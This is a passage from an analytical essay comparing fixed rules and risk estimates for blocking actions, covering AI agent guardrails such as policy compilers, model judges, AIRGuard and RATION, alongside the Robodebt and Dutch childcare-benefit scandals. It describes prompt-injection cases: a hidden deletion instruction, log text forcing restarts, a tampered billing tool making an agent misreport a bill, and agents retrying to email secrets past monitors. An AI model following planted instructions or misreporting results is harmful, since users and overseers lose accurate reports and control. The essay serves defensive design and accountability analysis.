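These cases do not support a general preference for rules over estimates. The drug rule worked as written but stopped treatment that patients needed, and Citigroup's limits also worked as written but let through $196 billion of mistaken orders. The classifier makes errors that nobody can predict case by case, yet it stopped a far larger number of dangerous commands than people did. The antibiotic prompts also used an estimate, and they changed prescribing without blocking anything.

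Rules have an advantage when someone discovers a mistake. Citigroup could add a limit on the whole basket without weakening any of its other limits. If an action must meet every condition on a list, adding a condition can block more harmless actions, but it cannot let through a harmful action that the list already blocked.

An estimate is harder to repair, because a change that corrects some errors can introduce others. Anthropic gave Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, two weeks to attack the classifier, and then improved it by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The change was clearly worthwhile, since the overall share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also tried to correct the classifier's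 mistakes about consent by rewording its instructions, but found no version that gained more than it lost.

Some designers use rules for a few actions and estimates for the rest. Auto mode now has a category of actions the classifier is never supposed to approve, such as sending secrets outside the company, and organisations can add their own. According to Vorwerck, engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, forbid commands that delete whole folders but let the classifier decide on other actions. Such a rule is easy to justify when the action is rarely necessary and a person can still do it by hand. Strom's rule met neither condition for the four patients whose treatment it delayed.

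The harm from blocking depends at least as much on how quickly someone can recover from a false block as on how often false blocks occur. Five false blocks for each correct one may be acceptable for a coding agent that can try again within seconds. In the hospitals Strom studied, the same ratio would have meant five patients waiting for a drug they needed for every dangerous prescription the software stopped.

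## Whether the conditions for blocking can be written in advance

Strom's rule about two drugs made no allowance for patients who needed both. A deterministic block can act only on conditions that a machine can check and that someone has written before the case arises. Legal theorists have long argued about how far such conditions can be written in advance and when doing so is worth the effort.

### Open texture, rules and standards

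H. L. A. Hart's best-known example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but less clearly a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. General words like "vehicle" have a core of settled meaning and a margin where the wording does not settle whether the rule applies, a feature Hart called "open texture". He thought that careful drafting could not remove the margin, because drafters cannot foresee every combination of facts. Their aim is also partly unsettled, because until a child arrives with an electric car, nobody has had to decide how much quiet to give up for the child's fun.

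In 1992 the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers set the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, before people act. A court works out the content of a standard, such as a ban on "excessive speed", afterwards. Rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule is the better choice when the same kind of case comes up often.

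Suppose a bank can either spend $20,000 writing and testing a rule for its software or have an employee judge each case for $5. The rule pays for itself after 4,000 cases. If a language model can judge each case for one cent, the rule takes 2 million cases to pay for itself. This comparison ignores the cost of wrong decisions, which may matter more, but it helps explain the interest in using models to apply standards to AI agents. A court applies a standard after the driver has driven, but a model can apply one before an agent's proposed action is executed, so a standard can block an action too.

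Some hard cases don't involve open texture. *Why deterministic policies break down for AI agents* (2026), an article from WorkOS, which sells access-control software, discusses an agent that may delete a document only if it belongs to the person the agent is acting for. Software can apply this rule by looking up who owns each document, though the rule seems to need judgement because the answer differs from one document to the next. The article argues that most cases that seem to need an AI's judgement can be settled by looking up a fact in this way, but it gives no count.

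WorkOS accepts that rules written in advance don't cover every case. A request can satisfy a rule and still defeat the purpose of the task, or combine actions in a way nobody anticipated. A refund cap is an exact figure, but customers write requests in their own words, and someone has to decide what they asked for.

### What a policy compiler can enforce

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested how effective written rules are on AI agents. Their system is a policy compiler, called PCAS in the first version of the paper, from February, and FORGE in the October version. People have to turn an English policy into rules themselves, writing them in Datalog, a logic language in which each rule derives new facts from known ones. The researchers wrote theirs with help from an AI model and checked them by hand. The compiler combines the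 rules with an existing agent system to produce a version in which a reference monitor checks each action before it executes.

The monitor keeps a graph of which messages and tool results led to which others. When the agent proposes an action, the monitor traces back through the graph to find everything the action depends on, and applies the rules to that history. For example, one rule blocks an email to an outsider if the agent has read both a sensitive file and a file from an untrusted source. The monitor permits an action only if at least one rule allows it and none denies it. If the monitor blocks the action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can try something else.

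The February test used six customer-service tasks from a public benchmark, three for an airline and three for a shop. The researchers chose tasks that could lead agents to break particular rules. In one, a customer who has booked a flight by accident learns that the airline does not refund accidental bookings, and then gives the reason as a "change of plans". Three models attempted each task five times with the compiler and five times without it, for 90 runs in each condition. The agents completed 84 runs correctly (93%) with the compiler, compared with 43 (48%) when they had the policy only as text in their instructions.

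The remaining 7% was six runs, all by GPT-5.2. In three it booked a flight with the wrong payment method or left out a passenger, and in the other three it mishandled a return and exchange. None of these mistakes broke a compiled rule. GPT-5.2 did equally badly on the return and exchange without the compiler, but with the compiler its successes on the booking task fell from four in five to two in five. The drop could be chance, or it could have happened because the agents in the compiled version no longer had the policy text in their instructions.

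The 93% is the rate of task completion. Compliance with the compiled rules was 100%, because the monitor blocks any action that breaks them. But the rules were a crude version of the airline's policy. To detect accidental bookings, they searched the customer's messages for strings such as "accident" and "mistake". Exact string matching does not remove the open texture of a word like "accident". A customer who wrote "I had a car accident and my health is poor" would be refused a cancellation, although the rules list health as a valid reason. A customer who was "sick of this airline" would be treated as having given a valid reason.

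In October Palumbo and colleagues reported a much larger test, with all 164 airline and shop tasks in the benchmark and 1,968 runs in each group. Both groups kept the policy text this time. From their figures, about 83% of runs were completed without the monitor and 86% with it. The gain came from tasks in which the monitor blocked something. Among airline tasks, success rose from 39% to 70% on those and stayed at 85% on the rest. The earlier rise from 48% to 93% is therefore a good guide to tasks chosen because they tempt the agent to break the policy, but not to ordinary customer service.

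The researchers had also rewritten the cancellation rules to rely mostly on the booking record. A customer can now cancel a business-class ticket for any reason, whereas the February rules would have stopped anyone who mentioned an accident from doing so. WorkOS recommends this remedy, which replaces a guess about words with a fact that software can look up. It does not work for customers who rely on travel insurance, because the software still has to tell from the conversation whether their reason concerns health or weather.

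A compiler also cannot enforce a rule that nobody has given it. Both companies' policies allowed agents only one tool call at a time, but nobody had translated this rule into Datalog. Agents broke it in about 34% of the airline turns in which they used tools, with or without the monitor.

### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden one

Suppose an agent is allowed to transfer up to $1,000 at a time, and it makes ten transfers of $900. A check that evaluates each call separately, as Uchibeke's does, will allow all ten, although they total $9,000.

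A running total fixes this. If the bank adds a daily limit of $5,000, the first five transfers bring the total to $4,500, and the software blocks the sixth because it would bring the total to $5,400. Running totals are also useful for actions that don't involve money. In an example from *RATION*, an attacker plants text in a log that leads an agent to restart a service so often that nobody can use it, although each restart is within the agent's permissions.

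A rule that limits a running total has to count the action under review. Palumbo and colleagues' rule for coding agents blocks further edits once more than 1,000 lines of changes are waiting for a security scan. It counts only the edits already made, so it would allow an edit of 5,000 lines and block the next one. This does little harm, because a separate rule requires a scan before the agent can publish the code. A rule for transfers written the same way would let an oversized transfer leave the bank.

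A limit on the total can also fail if the software checks two transfers at the same time. After four transfers of $900, both checks may start from a total of $3,600 and each approve another $900, even if the two together exceed the limit. To prevent this, the software has to check the total and reserve the amount in a single step.

Even a running total that works perfectly leaves gaps. One that resets at midnight would allow $4,500 at 11.50pm and another $4,500 at 12.10am. A total over the previous 24 hours would prevent this, but Palumbo and colleagues note that their policy language has no built-in way to represent time, so rule writers have to track it themselves using timestamps. Neither kind of total would stop an agent that sent $4,500 every day, or two agents that each had a separate total.

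Some harmful combinations of actions have no quantity to add up. For example, an agent may read a secret file once and then email an outsider once. Blocking this requires a rule about the sequence, such as the email rule described above, and someone has to think of the sequence before they can write the rule.

A running total can also block legitimate payments. An employer who pays ten part-time staff $900 each makes the same ten transfers as a thief who splits up $9,000, so even a correct total does not distinguish them.

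### Plain-language rules with a model as judge

*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Google feature, available as a preview, that enforces rules without requiring them to be translated into code. A company's legal or compliance staff write the rules in plain language. Whenever an agent proposes a tool call, a separate language model checks whether the call fits what the user asked for and whether it breaks any of the rules. If the call fails either test, the software replaces it with a denial message, so it never runs. The system logs the verdict and the reasons for it.

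In Google's example, a finance team's agent can search files, send email and delete drafts. Its one rule is that unannounced quarterly results may go only to addresses inside the company, however urgent the request or senior the person making it. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. The agent then reads a planning document in which someone has hidden an instruction to delete a folder of forecasts. The rule does not cover deletion, but the judge denies the call because the user did not ask for the folder to be deleted.

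Ordinary code could easily check one part of this rule, whether an address belongs to the company, but it is much harder to tell whether an email contains unreleased results. An employee might attach no figures but mention that the quarter was "well ahead of last year". A search for numbers or file names would miss this, while a language model might catch it. The model also needs facts such as the date of the earnings announcement, which Google advises customers to put in the agent's instructions if a rule depends on it.

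Google warns that verdicts "may vary" because they come from a language model. It recommends trying the rules in a mode that records verdicts without blocking anything, and using the feature alongside other controls. Variation makes decisions harder to audit and can let an agent succeed by retrying. If the judge wrongly allowed a forbidden email 5% of the time and its errors were independent, an agent that tried ten times would have about a 40% chance of getting it through. This estimate is rough because real errors are probably not independent, but agents do retry. In a test of planted instructions by Palumbo and colleagues, agents tried nine times over five runs to email secret plans to an outsider, and a monitor that applied a fixed rule blocked all nine attempts.

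Pogorelec also reports that the judge does not evaluate streamed responses, which reach the agent piece by piece as the model writes them. A company that uses streaming would therefore leave some tool calls unchecked, however good its rules were.

### Three designs that mix rules and estimates

Google's judge can both permit and block actions, whereas in *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) an estimate can only make the check stricter. *AIRGuard*'s principle is that anything an agent reads can inform its reasoning, but only the user, a trusted policy or explicit consent can authorise its actions.

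The system first puts each proposed call into a standard form that records the type of action, its target, its expected effect and the source that prompted it. It then checks whether the agent has authority to take the action. A web page cannot grant authority, and authority can narrow from one step to the next but not widen. For sensitive actions, the system also estimates the risk as low, ambiguous or high. Finally, it chooses one of seven responses, which include allowing the action, asking the user, running the action in isolation and blocking it. The system can block a high-risk action even if the agent has authority to take it. But a low risk estimate cannot make up for missing authority, so an attacker gains nothing by making an unauthorised action look safe.

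On one benchmark, AIRGuard cut the success rate of attacks against Claude Haiku 4.5 from 18% to 6%, but the share of harmless tasks the agent completed also fell, from 94% to 76%. Completion fell by 11 to 18 percentage points for the three other models tested. With GPT-5.4-mini, Qin and colleagues also tried putting the policy in the agent's instructions without enforcing it. This reduced attack success only from 22% to 17%, compared with 4% when the system enforced the policy.

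In one AIRGuard case, an agent was working on a presentation with a helper script that would have inserted a hidden note. AIRGuard did not have to recognise the script as malicious to stop it, because the agent had authority to read, write and reply, but not to run programs. However, the agent then reported that it could not complete the task, and the same restriction would have blocked a harmless script.

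If the agent has authority, the risk estimate is the main protection left. On a second benchmark, 17 attacks succeeded against two GPT models despite AIRGuard. In 11 of these, AIRGuard had failed to recognise the decisive action as risky.

*RATION* uses a language model's judgement before the agent starts work, when the model has not yet read any outside document that could mislead it. The model reads the user's request and extracts explicit limits, such as an approved recipient, a maximum payment or a maximum number of emails. It also matches the request to a category of similar past tasks, which supplies a list of permitted tools and thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact someone, and the amount of text processed. Ordinary code then does all the checking while the agent works.

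A call that breaks an explicit limit or uses an unlisted tool does not run, but unusual behaviour is only held while the agent reconsiders, and the threshold then rises. If the threshold rose by half each time, from 100 calls to 150, then 225 and so on, an agent that insisted on making 1,000 calls would be held only six times. In the tests, the agent that reconsidered was the same one that an attacker might have misled. The designers expect a user, where one is present, to decide whether to proceed.

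By default, each threshold is set so that 95% of past harmless runs stayed within it, so about 1 harmless run in 20 would trigger a hold on that measure. Uchibeke describes another system, AgentGuardian, that learns even its access rules from records of past runs. Learned rules may cover attacks that nobody foresaw, but they lack the guarantees of a fixed policy.

The table gives RATION's results on the AgentDyn benchmark as its checks were added one at a time, which shows how much each check contributed.

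| Checks in use | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Explicit limits on single actions | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| Explicit limits on totals added | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| List of permitted tools added | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| Thresholds for unusual behaviour added | 1.4% | 57.3% |

The limits taken from the user's request accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. The thresholds stopped most of the remaining attacks on this benchmark, though the agent completed somewhat fewer tasks, but they did not reduce successful attacks on a set of telecom tasks. This result complicates Kaplow's comparison. The explicit limits are rules, since they are fixed before the agent acts, but a model writes them for a single task in moments. Rules that take so little effort to write don't need to apply to thousands of cases to be worthwhile.

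The rules apply only to tool calls. In one test, an attacker changed a billing tool's description to instruct the agent to round bills up. The agent looked up the right customer, found a bill of $75.89 and told the user it was $80. The rules did not prevent this because every tool call was within the limits and the false amount appeared only in the answer.

Another Internet-Draft, *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026), proposes a third design, in which a system assesses the risk of each action and requires a matching level of proof before the action can proceed. At low risk, an agent might act alone. At a higher level, it would prepare a draft for a person to confirm, and at the highest, it would wait for a person's authorisation. Similarly, a person might need one form of identification for a minor action and several for an important one.

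The draft also suggests raising the requirement by one level as soon as a check on the agent's work fails, and lowering it again only after the agent has kept up a high pass rate for some time. RATION instead loosens a threshold immediately after each hold. The difference is reasonable if a hold usually means that a harmless task has run long, while a failed check means that something has gone wrong.

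| | AIRGuard | RATION | Zagarella's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the permissions come from | The user's task and trusted policy | The user's request and records of similar tasks | Whoever deploys the system |
| What a sign of high risk does | Adds a question, isolation or a block | Holds the call for reconsideration | Requires more proof or a person's approval |
| What a sign of low risk does | Cannot permit an action without authority | Cannot excuse a breach of an explicit limit | Lets the action proceed with less proof |

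The last row shows the main disagreement. Under the draft, a low score can let an agent act without human approval. Zagarella recognises that an attacker who can lower the score weakens the check without triggering a denial, and recommends protecting the score and watching for unexplained falls in the level of proof required.

### The choices that remain

These designs settle part of the dispute by using a risk estimate without letting it grant permission, so designers do not have to choose between a strict rule and a risk score. Ciappa's requirement of proper authority can be a strict condition, and the consequences of errors can still determine how closely to check authorized actions.

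The designs leave open which conditions should be strict and where to set the thresholds. AIRGuard blocks legitimate scripts if the agent's authority is defined narrowly, and relies more on the risk estimate if it is defined broadly. In RATION, someone has to decide which past tasks count as similar and how unusual behaviour must be to trigger a hold. The second choice seems to matter little, since changing the percentile threshold moved the attack success rate by less than one percentage point in the tests. Zagarella lets whoever deploys the system decide how to calculate the scores and how much proof each one needs.

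Solko-Breslin and colleagues carry probabilities through Datalog rules, which leaves fewer thresholds to choose and avoids losing information to early ones. Palumbo and colleagues list a similar extension as possible future work. Somebody still has to choose the final risk limit and write the rules that connect one fact to another.

Better information can sometimes remove the need for a more precise threshold. If the bank could not tell a payroll from a theft by adding up the transfers, it could ask the employer to register its staff's accounts in advance. The software could then allow ten payments of $900 to registered accounts and block the sixth payment to anyone else. A thief would have to get an account onto the register first, so the bank would need to check new entries at least as carefully as payments.

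## Who answers for a blocked action and for a scored one

Someone has to write the conditions for a block and choose the threshold for a score. When either choice harms a customer such as Mr H, the customer needs to know who made it and whether anyone can hold them accountable.

Accountability, as defined earlier, needs an actor that has to explain itself and a forum that can question and judge it (Bovens, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, 2007). In Mr H's case, Kroo was the actor and the Financial Ombudsman Service was the forum. Publishing information does not alone make an organisation accountable on this definition, because it does not enable anyone to question the organisation.

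The definition suggests four questions about any automated decision: who made it, on what grounds, who can challenge it, and what follows if it was wrong. Bovens also distinguishes accountability, which comes after the conduct, from control, which can direct it in advance. A block could therefore meet all the engineers' conditions for a control even if nobody had to justify what it stopped.

### What a block can put on record

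The main argument for blocks is that an organisation can prepare its answers before anything goes wrong. In Uchibeke's system, the sample refund policy has a name and a version number, and each rule has its own denial code. If an agent tries to refund more than its limit, the system returns the code for an exceeded limit and records it in the signed log. The agent can then tell the customer which limit stopped the refund. Lavi counts this kind of reason as an advantage of blocks over scores.

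This explains the grounds for a decision well, but not who made it. Uchibeke's sample policy has no field for an owner. A customer whose refund fails can find out which limit applied, but not who chose it or whom to ask about changing it.

Malka Sprung's *Governance Before Action*, a proposal sent to the Financial Stability Board in 2026, would fill this gap. A bank would need an "explicit institutional determination" before any consequential action that an AI system starts or substantially shapes. The determination would identify who is asking for the action, whose authority they are using, which obligations apply and which facts matter, and would end in permission, permission with conditions, refusal, or referral to a person. The AI model could propose the action and explain the result, but could not authorise the action.

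Every rule in Sprung's scheme needs an owner, a source, a rationale and a version history. For each decision, the bank records the rules it tested, the version in force, any override and the reason for it, and whether the completed action matched the authorised one. It also stores the model's explanation separately from the rules that produced the result, so a fluent explanation doesn't replace the actual reasons for the decision.

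Sprung wants people to answer mainly for writing the rules, turning them into code and handling referrals, because nobody can review an agent's actions in real time at scale. One of the Board's own case studies works this way, with an AI agent proposing new fraud-detection rules and a bank's analysts approving each one before it takes effect.

The proposal is one response to a consultation and does not represent the Board's view. Sprung founded a company that is developing such a system and has a patent pending. The paper shows that a prototype can meet the requirements, but it does not compare the results with those of any other design.

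### What the record leaves unproved

A complete record can prove that a bank followed its rule. In *Accountable Algorithms*, the Princeton CITP article that discusses airport searches, Kroll, Felten and colleagues call this procedural regularity. It means that an organisation made its decisions under an announced set of rules and applied them consistently in each case. Computer scientists can help an organisation prove four things:

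- It used the same rule for every decision.
- It fixed the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect.
- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce the decision.
- No interested party could influence any random input.

Kroll and colleagues add that none of this guarantees good policy. A benefits office that refused everyone born on a Tuesday could pass all four tests. Sprung concedes the same about determination records and points out that a deterministic system with a mistaken rule will repeat the mistake in every case.

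Kroll and colleagues also propose tools for enforcing some substantive choices, such as ignoring an applicant's race. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because bias often comes from wider social processes rather than from the code. For example, a lender could ignore race and still use income figures that reflect discrimination by employers.

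Consistency does help with the last of the four questions. Once a bank finds out that a rule was wrong, it can search its records for every decision the rule affected. Sprung suggests that bank examiners test whether a bank can do this.

It helps less with challenges. People who check only their own cases cannot see whether a rule treats one group worse than another, and they have little reason to report an error in their favour. Somebody has to be able to examine many decisions together.

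### Blocked actions have no outcome

Even a forum with access to every decision may be unable to count the false blocks. If a bank allows a fraudulent payment, the victim usually reports it, but if the bank blocks a payment, nobody observes what would have happened. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). An organisation learns the true outcome, or label, only for the cases its own decisions allow to proceed.

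In the invented example of 1,000 payments, a bank with a threshold of 75 blocked 20 payments, 12 of them legitimate.

| | What is true | What the bank can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds among the 980 payments it allowed | 2 | 2, once the victims report them |
| Frauds among the 20 payments it blocked | 8 | Unknown |
| Legitimate payments among the 20 it blocked | 12 | Unknown |

The bank caught 8 of 10 frauds and stopped 12 honest customers. If it counts every block as a fraud prevented, it will report that it caught 20 of 22 frauds, or 91%, without any false blocks. A new model trained on these records will learn to repeat the 12 mistakes.

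Complaints fill in some of the missing labels. But if only 3 of the 12 customers complain, the bank will think that 15% of its blocks were wrong when the true figure is 60%. Refused borrowers have a harder time showing that a decision was wrong than customers with genuine payments do, because they cannot prove that they would have repaid a loan they never received.

A bank can measure how often it blocks legitimate payments by releasing a random sample of the payments it would have blocked. Suppose it flags 2,000 payments and releases 100 of them. If 60 turn out to be legitimate, it can estimate that about 50% to 70% of its blocks are mistaken. The other 40 are frauds, and at $5,000 each they cost the bank $200,000. It could reduce this loss by testing only small payments, but the result might not hold for large ones. The test would be too risky for an AI agent's attempts to delete a production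 database.

Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method that needs no deliberate releases, provided that some decision-makers are stricter than others and cases reach them more or less at random. Suppose two analysts each receive 100 suspicious payments. The lenient one releases 90 and the strict one releases 60, of which 4 prove fraudulent. To test a model at the same strictness, the bank takes the lenient analyst's 90 payments and removes the 30 that the model scores highest. If only 2 of the remaining 60 were fraudulent, the model would probably have made better choices than the strict analyst. But the method gives no information about the 10 payments that even the lenient analyst stopped.

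Stopping an action hides what its outcome would have been, whether a strict rule or a score with a threshold stops it. A score that only informs people avoids this problem as long as the actions go ahead. Once people start refusing cases because of the score, their refusals hide outcomes too, as the judges' decisions on cash bail did.

The missing outcomes also distort accountability. A victim of fraud that was not blocked can show a forum exactly what they lost, but the harm from false blocks is spread among people who may not know they were affected. An organisation that answers only for visible errors therefore has a reason to block too much.

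### Who answers for a score

When a decision is based on a score, the hardest question is often who made it. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that outsiders can't tell who was responsible for what. At least three parties contribute to a refusal based on a credit score: the company that builds the model, the lender that sets the threshold, and the employee who signs the refusal.

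Suppose the lender wrongly refuses an applicant. The company that built the model can say it only supplied a probability. The manager who set the threshold can say she relied on the company's accuracy figures and never saw the application. The employee can say he followed the lender's policy. All three may be right, which may leave no one answerable for the refusal. The SCHUFA judgment partly closes this gap by giving the scoring agency its own duties when a lender draws strongly on its score.

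Without such a rule, the blame may fall on whoever was closest to the decision. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and the organisation behind it, while a human operator who had little control takes the blame. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had signalled it to close. Much of the blame went to the operators who misread the situation.

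Software developers who approve an AI agent's commands could end up in the same position. In Anthropic's study, most testers approved an obviously dangerous command. If such a command deleted a real company's data, the log would correctly record that a developer had approved it, but omit that the developer had already clicked through 50 harmless prompts and that someone else had designed the system to rely on those clicks.

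Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, argues that many laws create this situation. Green's 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. It also found that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and software companies shift responsibility to front-line staff. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

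Allegheny County's call workers caught many scores that were too low, which shows that people can sometimes catch a scoring tool's errors. Their example is consistent with Green's proposal, because the county could have offered their record as evidence.

A forum can also avoid the crumple zone by holding the whole organisation to account, which Bovens calls the corporate strategy. British regulators did this when they fined Citigroup for weak controls around its trader's mistaken order. Bovens thinks it fairer to judge each person by their own contribution, but the forum must then establish what each person did. The same difficulty can arise with a fixed rule, as it did in a long Australian scandal.

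### Robodebt and its fixed rule

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, began with pilots in 2015 and ended in 2019. A royal commission investigated it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reproduces the commission's overview.

The scheme compared the income people had declared each fortnight with the income employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the software divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights. It then treated the person as overpaid in any fortnight when this average was too high for the benefit they had received.

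In an invented example, a student works for half the year at $1,000 a fortnight and earns $13,000. She receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights and declares that she earned nothing in them. The averaging rule gives her an income of $500 in every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150, the rule produces an overpayment of $175 a fortnight. She now owes the government $2,275, and possibly a 10% penalty, although she reported everything accurately.

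The law based benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight. Lawyers in the social services department warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with it. The minister's briefing in February 2015 acknowledged that the plan needed a change in the law, but the proposal that reached Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and said no legislation was needed.

By 27 January 2017, the online system had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it covered. Their debt notices did not explain how the software had calculated the amounts.

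Robodebt shows that a scheme can apply its rules consistently and still be unlawful. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the scheme's business rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements", and ministers and officials then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. But the rules measured the wrong thing. The scheme also lacked one part of procedural regularity, because nobody had properly announced the rule. If the Cabinet proposal had described the averaging openly, ministers could have compared it with the law before any debts existed.

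People could challenge their debts before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won because averages did not prove what they had earned. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so others could not easily learn from them. In August 2018, an outside law firm sent the department draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but officials never had it finalised. The government stopped the practice only in November 2019, after two people had challenged it in the Federal Court.

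Bovens lists five kinds of forum: political, legal, administrative, professional and social. Robodebt faced nearly all of them, but Cabinet and the Ombudsman did not have the full facts. Tribunal members could overturn a debt but not the method behind it. Welfare groups and journalists described the errors publicly from late 2016 but could not impose consequences.

### What followed from Robodebt

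The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

Deciding which individuals were responsible took much longer. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found corrupt conduct by two of them. One official had misled colleagues in 2015 by telling them the scheme would not use averaging, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four, including the former minister Scott Morrison, accepting that he had relied on his department's advice. It did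 not refer anyone for prosecution, because the key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court.

An investigator could write Robodebt's rule in a single line, and everyone agreed on what it did, but it still took 11 years from Cabinet's approval to reach these findings. It can still be unclear who wrote a clearly worded rule, which supports Sprung's demand that someone record an owner for each rule.

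The royal commission also blamed automation. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's finding that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the commission called the system "extremely rigid", since the rules stayed in place until people changed them. Robodebt qualifies the earlier point that a mistaken rule is easier to repair than a mistaken estimate. The department's lawyers had identified the problem before the scheme started, but the people in charge did not want to repair it.

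Human involvement alone would not have helped. In the 2015 version, staff did the work by hand, but they still used employers' figures to raise debts against people who did not respond. The older process had worked better because staff checked the file, spoke to the person and could require an employer to provide more specific payment records. A member of staff who only signed off the averages would have been a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for errors they had little control over.

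### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the tax office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a risk-classification model to help choose which applications to check. The model gave each application a score between 0 and 1, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that the staff received no information on why an application had scored highly.

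The score affected who faced a very harsh set of rules, though it did not itself take away anyone's benefits. The tax office took an "all or nothing" approach, so a parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove she had paid the last €100 of her own share might have to repay it all. The office also treated groups of parents as suspects. *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (Dutch National Ombudsman, 2017) describes one such case, in which 232 families lost their benefits during an investigation into a childminding agency.

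When a model selects whom to check, the results can also seem to confirm its selections. Suppose there are 1,000 Dutch parents and 1,000 parents of other nationalities, and 20% of each group made a paperwork mistake. The model sends 50 of the Dutch parents and 300 of the others for review. If staff find mistakes in 20% of the files they review from each group, they will record 10 among the Dutch parents and 60 among the others. A tax office that looked only at these totals would conclude that foreign parents made six times as many mistakes. This is the selective labels problem again, because nobody learns about mistakes in the files that staff did not open.

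In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the parliamentary committee that investigated the affair concluded that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It criticised parliament, ministers, the tax office and the administrative courts. The government resigned the following month. The Dutch data protection authority dealt more directly with the model, finding that the tax office had used nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. It fined the tax office €2.75 million in 2021.

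### What a block could have stopped

A pre-execution block could have prevented much of the harm in both countries, but only if it had tested the right condition.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| What the software did | It averaged people's income and raised debts | It scored applications and selected some for checks |
| What official investigators mainly blamed | An unlawful rule, concealed legal advice and ineffective oversight | Harsh rules, failures by all branches of the state, and the use of nationality |
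| A condition that a block could have tested | Evidence of actual income exists for each fortnight | Someone has investigated this family before its payments stop |

The Australian condition would have been easy to program. The software already distinguished averaged figures from others, so it could have been set to block any debt based on an average. By January 2017, this would have held back the debts of 99,404 people. Staff would have needed to obtain real income records, which they had previously done for about 20,000 files a year. At that rate, the 866,857 possible overpayments in the original plan would have taken 43 years. The block would have removed most of the expected savings, so the department would probably not have installed it voluntarily.

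The National Anti-Corruption Commission proposes an earlier block, which would require a competent independent lawyer to confirm in writing that a budget measure of this kind is lawful before it goes to Cabinet. The commission thinks Robodebt would very likely have failed this test unless parliament had changed the law. Independence matters here because one of the department's own lawyers gave it an opinion supporting averaging in 2017, and the royal commission found that the opinion cited no legislation or case law for its main claim.

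In the Dutch case, a block could have kept a family's payments going until someone had investigated the family. Another check could have rejected any model that used nationality as an input. Discrimination would still have been possible, because other inputs can be closely related to nationality. Schneider's theorem also implies that a monitor that examines one decision can't determine whether a Dutch applicant would have received a different score.

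The "all or nothing" repayments would have been much harder to block. The highest administrative court accepted the tax office's strict reading of the law for years, until October 2019. If a programmer had turned that reading into a condition in 2015, the software would have required officials to demand the full amount. To write a fairer condition, someone would have had to know that the courts were wrong.

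In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the Dutch tax office, wrote in a memo that the office had acted wrongly in the childminding case and should compensate the parents. Managers did not follow her advice. As in Australia, people inside the organisation knew enough to write a better condition but had no power to stop anything.

Several of the Australian recommendations would give outsiders a better chance of finding a bad rule. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments tell people in plain language when they automate decisions, give them a clear way to seek review, and make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level rulings on social security, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. Such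 a body could examine a method across thousands of cases, which the individual appeals against Robodebt did not do.

Terry Carney is a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging helped one colleague decide that it was unlawful. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney concludes that the reforms protect individual rights better and may help with harms that affect many people at once, but do little about the more powerful structural causes. The royal commission had pointed to one of these causes when it found that politicians had for years described people on welfare as a burden on taxpayers, and that the evidence showed very little fraud.
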